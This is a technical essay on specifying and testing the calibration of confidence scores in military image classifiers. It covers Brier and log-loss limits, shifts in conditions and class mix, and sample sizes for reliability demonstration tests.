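Raising the limit for hard imagery doesn't help much. A limit of 0.17 would admit the calibrated classifier, but also one that is right 80% of the time and scores every answer 0.90. To keep the gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.05, the office would have to set the limit at 0.1625, only 0.0025 above the calibrated classifier's score. In a test of 1,000 images, chance variation in the number of right answers gives that score a standard error of about 0.0076, three times the margin.

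A calibration fault above the decision threshold can have almost no effect on the Brier score. In version 1 of the drone classifier, the 400 answers on which the crew acted had a calibration gap of 0.17. That gap adds about 0.0012 to a Brier score of roughly 0.165, so correcting it would improve the score by less than 1%.

### Limiting the reliability term alone

An office could drop the terms that depend on accuracy and set a limit only on the reliability term. The calibrated classifier on hard imagery would then pass with a value of zero. But the reliability term is a form of calibration error that averages squared gaps over all answers, so, like ECE, it can be low even when one confidence band is poorly calibrated.

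A limit on the Brier score's calibration term would not reject the overconfident classifier either. Squaring a tolerance of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.0025, and the classifier's term is 0.0024. The classifier would also meet a limit of 0.05 on ECE or on the gap in the top band, because the gap between 0.999 and 0.95 is only 0.049. Yet it makes 50 times as many errors as its scores imply, so percentage points are a poor unit close to certainty. For high decision thresholds, the office could add a limit on the ratio, such as no more than twice as many errors as the scores imply. A fair test would need enough answers, because if the scores imply only one error, a perfectly calibrated classifier still has about an 8% chance of making three or more.

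The reliability term is also harder to compute than its formula suggests. Weather forecasters tend to use round numbers, so many forecasts share a value. A neural network's scores are nearly all different, so each group of equal scores usually holds one answer, with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Lane notes that resolution then cancels uncertainty, and reliability equals the entire Brier score. Grouping the scores into bands avoids this, but the three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score.

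Siegert's neater solution is to define the terms as differences between scores. Reliability becomes the Brier score of the delivered confidence scores minus the Brier score after recalibration, and the tester may choose any sensible recalibration method. But *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that recalibrating and measuring on the same answers overstates what recalibration could gain. A perfectly calibrated classifier that is right about 80% of the time, tested on 1,000 answers in 20 bands, would have a reliability term of about 0.0032 by chance and would usually exceed the limit of 0.0025.

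### Scoring against a reference forecast

Meteorologists handle differences in difficulty by comparing a forecast with a simple alternative. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the alternative's. Brier's forecaster had a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55 compared with a constant forecast of 0.3. Compared with a constant score equal to overall accuracy, A has a skill of 0.19 and B has a skill just below zero. The overconfident classifier with scores of 0.999 has a skill of −0.05, so a requirement for positive skill would reject it.

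A forecast's measured improvement depends on the alternative it is compared with. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, using a score related to the Brier score but designed for quantities. The forecasts had an error of 0.138. This was 37% lower than the 0.22 error of an alternative based on the full range of past summers, but only 23% lower than the 0.18 error of one based on the previous summer's temperature. Siegert argues that the alternative should be whatever people would use if the forecast were unavailable. For a target classifier, that may be the version already in the field or an analyst working unaided.

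Using each classifier's own accuracy as the reference can mislead an office that is comparing bidders. The classifier that is right 95% of the time and always scores 0.95 then has zero skill, while A, which is right 80% of the time, has 0.19. Yet with the payoffs used earlier, a crew would gain 500 units per 1,000 answers from the 0.95 classifier and only 250 from A. The office needs one reference for all bidders, such as a forecast that gives each class its base rate in the test set, with the Brier score computed over all the classes.

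### Log loss near certainty

Log loss, or cross-entropy loss, is also strictly proper, and its logarithm heavily penalizes confident errors. A wrong answer with a confidence score of 0.95 receives a penalty of 3.0, one with a score of 0.999 receives 6.9, and one with a score of 1 receives an infinite penalty, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Log loss separates the two classifiers that are right 95% of the time more clearly than the Brier score does. It is 0.199 for the calibrated one and 0.346 for the overconfident one, an increase of 74%, while the Brier score increases by 5%. For this reason, Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, prefers log loss where extreme errors could have extreme consequences. Ferrer's example is a medical program that occasionally gives a zero probability of a tumour to a patient who has one. Ferrer argues that such a program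 should probably not be used at all.

Lane sees a danger in the same property, because a few mislabelled test images can dominate the result. Suppose ten of 1,000 images have wrong labels and the classifier gives the true class 0.999 on each. Those images count as confident errors and add 0.069 to the log loss, about a third of the calibrated classifier's total. They add only 0.010 to the Brier score. Labels on military images are often hard to verify, so the office might treat any score above 0.999 as 0.999 and recheck the labels behind the errors that add most to the log loss. Rechecking only those would favour the contractor, so the office should also recheck a random sample.

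Like the Brier score, log loss mixes accuracy with calibration. The calibrated classifier on hard imagery has a log loss of 0.50, so any limit that rejected the overconfident classifier would reject the calibrated one too.

### Measuring the cost of decisions

Ferrer argues that an evaluation should measure the cost of the decisions that the scores lead to. The evaluator lists the possible true classes and the possible actions, and assigns a cost to each combination. The software or its user then takes the action with the lowest expected cost according to the scores, and the evaluator averages the resulting costs. Finally, the evaluator divides that average by the average cost of the best policy that ignores the images. A value above 1 means the user would be better off without the software.

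For the example crew, acting on a wrong answer costs 9, ignoring a right one costs 1, and the decision threshold is 0.9. On 1,000 answers:

| Classifier or policy | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers ignored | Average cost | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 325 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Never act | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under a requirement for a normalised cost of at most 0.8, A would pass and B would fail, and a commander could see why. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already uses expected cost in its regular evaluations of speaker recognition, so there is a government precedent.

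The method can also include a third action, such as abstaining and sending an image to an analyst. In a simulated two-class test by Ferrer, the penalty for abstaining was one hundredth of the penalty for an error. The system abstained on 61.5% of items when its scores were miscalibrated, compared with 41.1% when they were calibrated. For a program office, the extra abstentions would require more analyst time.

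Expected cost at a threshold of 0.9 cannot distinguish the two classifiers that are right 95% of the time, because a crew would act on every answer from both. If a wrong strike cost 99 instead of 9, the threshold would be 0.99. The crew would then ignore the calibrated classifier's answers, at an average cost of 0.95, and act on all of the overconfident one's, at an average cost of 4.95. Ferrer accepts that expected cost suits only well-defined applications that will not change. Units change their decision thresholds, and someone would have to defend a contract that counted a strike on a civilian bus as equal to nine missed launchers.

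Strictly proper scores remove the need to choose a threshold by averaging the expected loss over all of them. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The defence of ECE above used a loss of t for acting on a wrong answer at threshold t and 1 − t for ignoring a right one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this loss is c²/2 for a wrong answer with score c and (1 − c)²/2 for a right one, which is half the Brier penalty in each case. Only 5% of the weight falls on thresholds above 0.95, which is why a fault there has so little effect on the score.

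Ferrer goes further and says that metrics that measure calibration alone should be used only to diagnose a classifier during development. For that purpose, Ferrer recommends calibration loss, which is how much a proper score falls after recalibration on separate data. In a simulation with ten classes, one of which made up 90% of the items, Ferrer computed scores as if a different class were the common one. ECE was only 2%, but recalibration cut log loss by 74%. Some of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 89% to about 97%, because this recalibration method can change the classifier's answers as well as its scores.

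Ferrer is right that nobody should choose a classifier on calibration error alone, but there is a good reason to keep a separate calibration limit in an acceptance test. A developer can recalibrate a classifier that has a low expected cost but poorly calibrated scores. The crew that receives it usually can't, and has to take the displayed number as it is. A limit on total expected cost lets a contractor make up for wrong scores with better accuracy.

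### Where a Brier limit earns its place

The office should set a Brier limit as well as a calibration limit when people will use scores across much of the scale, for example to merge target lists from several sensors or to serve units with different decision thresholds. The calibration limit guards against scores that are wrong, while the Brier limit also guards against scores that are calibrated but too uniform to be useful. The office should finalize the test images first, then set a separate Brier limit for each operating condition, based on prototype results or the fielded version's score on the same images.

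If crews act at a single threshold, an accuracy requirement and a minimum share of answers above the threshold serve much the same purpose as a Brier score requirement and are easier to explain. The Brier score is then more useful for choosing between bidders. The office could recalibrate every bidder's classifier on the same labelled images and compare the Brier scores on a different set. Recalibration removes much of the miscalibration, which is easy to correct, so the remaining differences in score mainly reflect accuracy and resolution.

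Small differences in Brier score can matter. Of the two calibrated classifiers compared earlier, the one that scores every answer 0.90 has a Brier score of 0.090, and the one that divides its answers between 0.98 and 0.82 has a Brier score of 0.084. Only the second is useful to a crew with a threshold of 0.95. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each Brier score is about 0.0024, so a difference of 0.006 would be fairly clear. With 1,000 images, it could easily be due to chance.

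## Calibration measured when conditions change

A classifier computes its confidence score from the image alone, so the same image gets the same score whether the system is deployed in a desert or a forest. How often predictions with that score are correct depends on the mix of images the classifier receives, which can change after the acceptance test with no change to the software.

Suppose a classifier is right on 82% of the woodland-edge images it scores 0.90 and 98% of the open-ground images it scores 0.90. The test has equal numbers of each, so accuracy at that score is 90% and the classifier appears well calibrated. The unit then deploys to a forested region, where woodland-edge images make up 80% of those scored 0.90, and accuracy at that score falls to 85%.

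Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its true class does not. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that calibration carries over to new images if and only if, at each score, the new images have the same average chance of belonging to the class as the old ones. If the classifier above had been right on 90% of both kinds of image, the extra woodland would not have affected its calibration. The acceptance images therefore need to match the field only in the respects that change how often a given score is right, and those have to be found by measurement.

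### Recalibrating on clean images

In the best-known measurement, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, then tested them on distorted copies of the ordinary test photographs. They used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities, which made 80 distorted versions of each test set. The object in each photograph stayed the same, so its label still applied.

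They compared several ways of producing a confidence score, including the plain softmax score and temperature scaling fitted on clean images. An ensemble averaged the scores of ten separately trained networks, and dropout switched off random parts of one network and averaged the results of many runs. The table gives the ECE across the 80 distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper quartile.

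| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling was better than no recalibration, and on the mildest CIFAR-10 distortions it beat the ensemble. Its advantage shrank as the distortion increased. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 0.180, more than three times a limit of 0.05. The temperature is one fixed number chosen to suit clean images, so it does not adjust when accuracy drops. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements after random changes to the inputs, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from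 0.097 to 0.113.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually lead to better calibration on shifted data. A contractor who recalibrates a model on clean images and then passes an acceptance test on clean images has therefore shown little about the model's calibration on hazy ones.

### Do newer networks hold up better?

Those networks are now old, and a contractor could fairly object to being judged by them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Calibration still got worse as distortion increased, but more slowly for vision transformers and another recent design than for older networks. In most families, larger models also held their calibration better under distortion. On several collections of unusual photographs and drawings, the families that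 combined accuracy and calibration best on ImageNet remained the best.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 result, because Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared ways of producing scores from the same kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared kinds of network. The calibration benefit of a contractor's choice of network design may carry over to new conditions even when the benefit of recalibration doesn't.

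*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation models are typically underconfident on ordinary test images and become well calibrated, or slightly overconfident, under severe shift. This may be partly because the overconfidence that shift adds offsets the models' initial underconfidence. If so, a contractor who recalibrates such a model on clean images will raise its confidence scores, and the model may then be overconfident in the field. An office that saw only the clean results would count the recalibration as an improvement.

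Artificial distortions are also a poor substitute for real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the change was real, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from new locations. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For a single model, the most effective recalibration method added a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the recalibration set. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under the original ones. A contract that tests calibration only in clear weather may therefore discourage the contractor from choosing the version that would be best calibrated in bad weather.

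The evidence closest to military imagery is less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial photographs, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels. They kept each model fixed and trained only a simple final layer. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. At the third level of motion blur, it was 66%.

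Nearly all the models became overconfident. The eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 at the third level of cloud, and 0.403 after temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images. Models pretrained on everyday photographs did better, at 0.241 before scaling and 0.251 after, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. An office can't assume that a model built for overhead imagery will have more trustworthy confidence scores when the weather changes.

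Lehmann and colleagues also compared the models' ranking by calibration error on clean images with their ranking at the third level of cloud. The agreement was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. An office that chose between bidders by their calibration on clean images would have done about as well choosing at random. *MVC-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in medical models that read images and text. The ranking of seven calibration methods on familiar data did little to predict their ranking on data from elsewhere, and for most models reading eye scans the two rankings were unrelated or reversed.

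Under severe cloud, telling crews to ignore the 10% of answers with the lowest scores brought almost no gain in accuracy either, because many wrong answers had high scores. Changing the type of final layer in the model roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

The clouds were synthetic, accuracy had already collapsed at the third level, and nobody retrained the full models, though retraining might have changed the outcome. The results show that a good result on clean data can't replace a test in bad weather, but they don't predict how large the error will be for a particular military classifier.

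In their hardest test, Dong and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and applied it to photographs of house numbers. Its ECE was 61.9%, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 61.3%. Their own method, which also trains on unlabelled images from the new conditions, reduced it to 21.5%. With labelled images from the new conditions, the ECE was 1.03%. The shift from handwriting to house numbers is extreme, but the order of the results suggests that labelled images from the conditions that matter are a better use of money than a more sophisticated recalibration method. The office needs such images for its test anyway.

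### The same evidence at a different base rate

Confidence can also become wrong when every vehicle looks as it did in the test. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift from prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the appearance of each class does not. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) gives the example of a person with flu symptoms, who is much more likely to have flu during flu season than at other times of year.

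Suppose an acceptance test for a classifier that sorts vehicles into military and civilian uses 5,000 of each. The classifier gives a score of 0.95 for "military" to 1,900 of the military vehicles (38%) and 100 of the civilian ones (2%). Of those 2,000 vehicles, 95% are military, so the score is calibrated.

The unit then patrols a region where 5% of vehicles are military, so 10,000 vehicles include 500 military and 9,500 civilian ones. The classifier still gives 0.95 to 38% of the military vehicles (190) and 2% of the civilian ones (also 190), so half of the answers displayed at 0.95 are wrong. With the payoffs used earlier, acting on every such answer would gain 1,000 units at the test's mix (1,900 − 900) and lose 1,520 units on patrol (190 − 190 × 9).

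Bayes' theorem gives the same result without counting vehicles. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × strength of the evidence

A military vehicle gets this score 19 times as often as a civilian one (38% / 2%), and this ratio is the strength of the evidence. In the test, the odds that a vehicle was military were 1 to 1 before seeing the image, so they were 19 to 1 afterwards, a probability of 0.95. On patrol, the odds beforehand are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 19 gives 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50.

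| Share of military vehicles | True probability behind a displayed 0.95 | Displayed score needed for a true 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.994 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.9995 |

The last column shows why a unit can't simply raise its decision threshold. At a 5% share, it would need a displayed score of 0.997 to be 95% sure. Few test images will have scores that high, and a small calibration error at those scores matters a great deal.

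Errors lower on the scale can grow as well. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that when the base rate changes, an error in the log odds stays the same size but the resulting error in probability may not. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.95 on a balanced test set when the correct score is 0.90. The displayed odds are 19 to 1 and the true odds are 9 to 1, a gap of 0.05 in probability. At a base rate of 5%, the adjusted score is 0.50 but the true probability is 0.32, a gap of 0.18. A tolerance set on a balanced test set may therefore allow much larger errors in the field.

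According to *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on the original data, needs a correction when the class proportions change, so better engineering of the classifier would not remove the need for one.

### Writing the mix into the contract

A requirement for calibrated scores is incomplete unless it states the mix of classes for which they must be calibrated. Otherwise, the same classifier could pass the contractor's test on a balanced set and fail the government's test on realistic patrol footage, and both results would be correct.

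The simplest solution is to specify a fixed reference mix, such as "5% military and 95% civilian vehicles". The contractor adjusts the scores to that mix before delivery, and the tester checks them at the same mix. This suits a system with one steady use. The mix should describe the objects that reach the classifier, which may differ from those in the region. If another program or an analyst filters the images first, military vehicles may make up 30% of what remains.

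A system that moves between missions needs scores that can change with the mix of classes. With more than two classes, the software multiplies the score for each class by that class's share in the field divided by its share in the data behind the scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 0.7 for tank, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for bus, based on equal numbers of each. If the field has 10% tanks, 60% trucks and 30% buses, the multipliers are 0.3, 1.8 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are 0.32, 0.55 and 0.14, and the answer changes from "tank" to "truck". Unlike temperature scaling, this adjustment can change accuracy, so the accuracy requirement has to apply to the adjusted answers. The contract also has to ask for jointly calibrated scores for all the classes and for the class shares in the contractor's training and recalibration data, because the adjustment needs both.

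Someone also has to know the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the field. An intelligence officer could estimate it, or the software could infer it from unlabelled images. In the two-class example, 38% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones score 0.95. If 3.8% of all the vehicles seen on patrol get that score, the military share must be 5%, because 0.38 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.038. More refined methods use all the scores, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

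The inference also fails if the vehicles start to look different. Suppose haze halves the share of military vehicles that score 0.95, to 19%, and leaves the civilian share alone. Only 2.85% of vehicles would then get that score, and the same calculation would give a military share of 2.4% instead of 5%, so the software would lower its scores for "military" because of the weather.

There is a reasonable objection to any automatic adjustment. At a 1% share, a displayed 0.95 becomes 0.16, so a unit that expects few enemy vehicles will see low scores for the ones that do appear. A wrong estimate of the mix could hide an attack. The answer is to make the assumption visible and let the crew change it, for example:

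"Confidence scores shall be calibrated for the reference mix in the test plan. If the operator selects another mix, the software shall adjust all class scores by Bayes' theorem and display the mix in use."

The tester can then check the scores at the reference mix and at one or two others. A unit worried about missing an attack can lower its threshold for looking at an image while keeping a high threshold for firing.

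### Conditions to name

The mix of classes is one part of an operating condition. The rest is how the vehicles look to the sensor. The limits in this table are invented, but a specification needs equally definite limits for each row.

| Condition | Example of a stated limit | What to record with each test image |
|---|---|---|
| Target variant | Named models, with and without added armour or netting | Model and fittings, and how the collector confirmed them |
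| Range | At least 25 pixels across the vehicle | Distance and number of pixels across the vehicle |
| Aspect | All sides, with the camera 30 to 70 degrees above the horizon as seen from the vehicle | Vehicle heading relative to the camera, and camera angle |
| Sensor | Named daylight and thermal cameras | Camera, settings and software version |
| Weather and light | Visibility of at least 3 km, by day and at dusk | Visibility, cloud, rain and time of day |
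| Clutter | Open ground, woodland edge and town, with up to a third of the vehicle hidden | Background and share of the vehicle hidden |
| Objects outside the known classes | Tractors, excavators and burnt-out wrecks | What the object is, although the classifier has no class for it |

Range is better stated in pixels than in kilometres alone, because a new lens changes the image the classifier receives at a given distance. The definition of "sensor" has to include the processing software, since an update that sharpens or compresses images also changes the classifier's input.

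The last row is the easiest to forget. A classifier with 20 classes has to divide its confidence among those 20 even when an image shows something else, such as a tractor, so every answer it gives for that image is wrong. Version 2 of the drone classifier gave 400 answers at 0.95 and got 380 right. If the test also included 1,000 images of objects outside its classes, and 5% of them scored 0.95, there would be 50 more wrong answers and accuracy at 0.95 would fall from 95% to 84%. Ovadia and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers trained on genetic sequences from ten kinds of bacteria and tested on a mixture that included 60 other kinds. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the answers it scored 0.9 or above.

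The requirement has to state what share of the test images will show unknown objects. Adjusting for the class mix can't account for these objects unless the classifier has an "other" class, so the office may want to require one.

### Choosing the few to test separately

Three variants, three ranges, four aspects, two sensors, three kinds of weather and three backgrounds make 648 combinations. No office can collect enough high-scoring answers in each combination to judge calibration there. It has to test a handful separately and cover the rest with a mixed set.

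Prototype results should determine which conditions need their own test. The tester changes one condition at a time and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy above the decision threshold. If the gap is the same for front and side views, aspect doesn't need its own test, because it follows from Dong and colleagues' result that changing the proportion of side views won't worsen calibration. If the gap grows from 0.02 in clear air to 0.15 in haze, haze needs its own test.

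Distorting existing labelled images is a cheap way to do this screening because it needs no new flights. But Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic changes don't always hold for real ones, so the acceptance test itself should use real haze. Screening one condition at a time will also miss faults that appear only when conditions combine, so the office should add at least one difficult but plausible combination, such as a distant, half-hidden vehicle in haze.

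The choice should also depend on the consequences of an error and on whether crews can recognise the condition. A condition that crews rarely meet may still deserve its own limit if they will be firing near civilians in it. Crews can act on a finding that scores are unreliable when visibility is below 3 km, but they may not be able to act on one about a certain camouflage paint if the target is too far away for them to see the paint. The contractor would have to fix that kind of fault, because a warning would be useless.

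Each chosen condition needs its own pass or fail result. The office should announce the list of conditions before the contractor finishes training, so that the contractor can collect suitable data, but it should withhold the test images. In some conditions the classifier may be so inaccurate that no calibration limit is worth testing, and the better requirement may be that the system shows no score.

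### When a representative test set is the wrong one

A random sample of what the system will see gives an unbiased estimate of average performance, but it can be the wrong acceptance set when rare cases matter most. If 0.2% of the vehicles on a patrol are missile launchers, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about 20 of them, and perhaps five will score above the decision threshold. The test would provide plenty of evidence about cars but almost none about the launchers, which are the reason the army bought the system. The same problem arises with fog in a dry region and with decoys.

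The office should therefore collect far more examples of rare classes and difficult conditions than random sampling would supply. But these cases will then be more common in the set than on patrol, so scores calibrated on the set will be miscalibrated there.

To resolve this conflict, the tester weights each image by its class's share in the field divided by its share in the test set. In the two-class example, the test set was half military and the field is 5% military, so each military image counts as 0.1 and each civilian image as 1.9. The 1,900 right answers at 0.95 confidence then count as 190, and the 100 wrong ones also count as 190. Weighted accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as on patrol, although the tester used only the balanced set. The tester can reuse the same images for any other mix the office names.

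Weighting makes the result depend heavily on the 100 civilian errors, because each civilian image now counts 19 times as much as a military one. A test set meant for low base rates needs many more civilian vehicles than a balanced one, especially those that resemble military vehicles. Weighting also works only for recorded features. If nobody noted the background, no one can later reweight the results for a region with more woodland.

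The test data need documentation as a whole as well as image by image. The record should give the number of images for each class and condition, state which flight or site each image came from, and identify any that are simulated or altered. It should also list the images that the testers left out and why. Analysts often drop images whose true class they can't confirm. These tend to be the distant or half-hidden ones, so leaving them out makes the classifier look better calibrated than it is.

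### No list covers the battlefield

An experienced tester will object that testing in named conditions gives false comfort. The enemy will paint, cover and modify vehicles in ways that nobody listed, and has good reason to look for conditions in which the classifier fails. Conditions also interact, and the Department of Defense accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. On this view, even if a classifier passes in six named conditions, those conditions will never exactly match the ones it meets in use.

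The objection is correct about coverage, but leaving the conditions out of the requirement doesn't improve coverage. Testers still check the score only on whatever images happen to be in the test, and the crew doesn't know what conditions those images cover. If the requirement states the conditions, the crew knows where the score has been checked and where it hasn't. A commander who knows that no one tested the score in snow can ask for a second sensor or a human observer before acting on it.

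This reply works only if the crew is told where the boundary lies, and a list in a contract annex won't tell them. The system already has data on some of the conditions, such as the camera, the time and the number of pixels across the vehicle. It can compare these with the tested limits and show its answer without a score when one of them falls outside. Camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles are harder to handle, because the score gives no reliable warning of them. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using signals from inside the network, such as how far an image lies from the training images, but they leave open whether these would produce better-calibrated predictions. A contract could require such a warning as a separate function with its own test, but shouldn't count it as evidence that the scores are calibrated.

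The contractor will want a narrow boundary, because the classifier can't fail in a condition that the boundary excludes. The government should therefore set the minimum list of conditions from the mission and let the contractor add to it. If the classifier can't meet the limit in haze, the office can still accept it for clear weather, at a lower price and with no score shown in haze. Crews would then know about the gap before they operate in haze.

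## Reliability demonstration tests and the size of a calibration test

A requirement can limit the accuracy of high-scoring answers separately for each condition that matters, but that doesn't determine how many answers the tester has to check. Four right answers out of four prove very little, and collecting thousands may cost more than the program can afford. The military has dealt with the same question in hardware for decades, and most of its method also applies to classifiers.

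### How the military accepts hardware on a sample

Buyers use a reliability demonstration test to decide whether to accept a vehicle, gun or radio, based on its failures in a limited trial. *Reliability Demonstration*, part of a British defence manual hosted by the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), explains that testers run a sample of items in conditions that represent operational use. The buyer then accepts or rejects the population, meaning the items still to be produced, based on the result.

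The consumer's risk is the chance that the test accepts a bad system, and the producer's risk is the chance that it rejects a good one. In the Army's usage, the consumer is the government and the producer is the contractor (Ellner and Mioduski, 1992, *Operating Characteristic Analysis for Reliability Growth Programs*).

An operating characteristic curve shows both risks at once. It plots the chance of passing the test against the system's true performance, which nobody knows. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, uses such curves to choose the length of a test. In one of its examples, the consumer's risk stays at 10% while the tester allows more failures and drives further:

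| Failures allowed | Miles of testing | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,780 | 58% |
| 2 | 10,645 | 50% |
| 3 | 13,362 | 43% |
| 4 | 15,988 | 37% |
| 5 | 18,550 | 32% |

These figures correspond to a required minimum of 2,000 miles between failures and a good system that averages 4,000. The shortest test would have more than a 50% chance of rejecting a vehicle twice as reliable as required.

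Reliability engineers call the ratio between those two values the discrimination ratio. According to SaRS, it is usually between 1.5 and 3, and 2 is common. A larger ratio shortens the test, but the contractor then has to build something far better than the minimum to be reasonably sure of passing. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the Air Force's test community, warns that testers who ignore the distance between the two values misjudge their risk. DOT&E has no default for either risk and expects each program to justify its own.

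### What the reliability contract language supplies

*R&M Engineering Contract Language for the Major Capability Acquisition (MCA) Pathway* (2022), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, gives the department's model contract wording for reliability and maintainability (R&M). It rules out requirements that a tester can't verify, such as "minimize the number of new tools". A calibration requirement that states a measure and a limit meets that standard.

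Much of the guide concerns what counts as a failure, and a classifier's errors need to be defined just as carefully. The contract and test plan have to settle before the test whether "truck" is a wrong answer for a launcher with its missiles removed, and what happens when two analysts disagree about a blurred image. In the guide's sample wording, a joint board of contractor and government staff decides which failures are relevant. A similar board could rule on disputed labels, as long as its members don't know what the classifier answered.

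Under the guide, the contractor is also responsible only for failures that its design can influence. Depending on the contract, that may exclude failures of government-supplied equipment, unless the contractor's design caused them. For a classifier, the equivalent is misclassifying an image from a government camera with a cracked lens. If the office tests before the design is mature, the guide recommends an interim requirement, so a prototype could have a lower minimum accuracy requirement than the final delivery.

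Its sample paragraph on the system-level demonstration requires a government-approved test procedure but gives no confidence level or acceptable risk, so an office that copies it has to supply both.

Two radios from the same production line may differ, but every copy of a classifier is identical. The guide notes that the randomness that stresses software comes from outside it, so the sample in a calibration test is a sample of images. The 2022 guide treats behaviour in the field as the main evidence of software reliability. This works for crashes but poorly for calibration, because a crew seldom learns what the vehicle really was. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025) advises against writing a hardware-style failure analysis of software into contracts, partly because it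 leads engineers to assign arbitrary probabilities. It favours clear specifications and thorough testing instead.

### Forty-five answers without an error

The simplest plan allows no errors. Suppose the crew acts on answers in the top band, those scored 0.95 or above, and the office wants 90% confidence that at least 95% of them are right. If exactly 95% were right, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.95 to the power n, which first drops below 10% at n = 45. A classifier that got 95% or fewer of these answers right would therefore pass a 45-answer test at most one time in ten. Showing 99% with the same confidence takes 230 answers without an error.

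If 4% of answers fall in the top band, collecting 45 top-band answers takes an average of 1,125 test images for each operating condition, and collecting 230 takes 5,750. With exactly 1,125 images, the tester would get fewer than 45 almost half the time. About 1,350 images give a 90% chance of reaching 45. The tester can put the images in random order before the test and count the first 45 top-band answers, to avoid disputes afterwards about which ones to use.

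The tester can run the classifier on unlabelled images and establish the true class only for those that score 0.95 or above. Checking the minimum share of high-scoring answers requires no labels. This saves little labelling on a test range, where the true class is already known, but a lot on archive footage.

The plan's weakness is the producer's risk. A classifier whose top scores average 0.97 and whose top answers are right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the band. Yet it gets 45 in a row right only 25% of the time (0.97 to the power 45), so the test rejects it three times out of four.

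### Allowing some errors

To lower that risk, the office has to allow errors and test more answers. For a chosen number of allowed errors c, the tester increases n until a classifier with a 5% error rate would make c errors or fewer at most 10% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k) ≤ 0.10, summed over k from 0 to c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Three such plans have these chances of passing:

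| Plan | Images at a 4% share | Truly 95% right | Truly 97% right | Truly 98% right | Truly 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 answers, no errors | 1,125 | 10% | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| 184 answers, up to 5 errors | 4,600 | 10% | 52% | 83% | 99% |
| 628 answers, up to 24 errors | 15,700 | 10% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

Each row gives four points on a plan's operating characteristic curve. The last plan holds both risks to 10% but needs fourteen times as many images as the first. At a discrimination ratio of 2, where a good classifier is wrong 2.5% of the time, the office could hold both risks to 10% with a test of 377 answers that allows up to 13 errors. That test would need 9,425 images.

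The military's practice of stating both a threshold and an objective fits this calculation well. The office fixes the consumer's risk for a classifier at the threshold (95% here) and the producer's risk for one at the objective (97%). A contractor can then see from the requirement how good the classifier has to be to pass reliably. If the market can supply 99%, the plan with 184 answers is a sensible choice. If 97% is the best anyone can do, passing a small test depends largely on chance, and bidders will raise their prices to cover the risk of failing.

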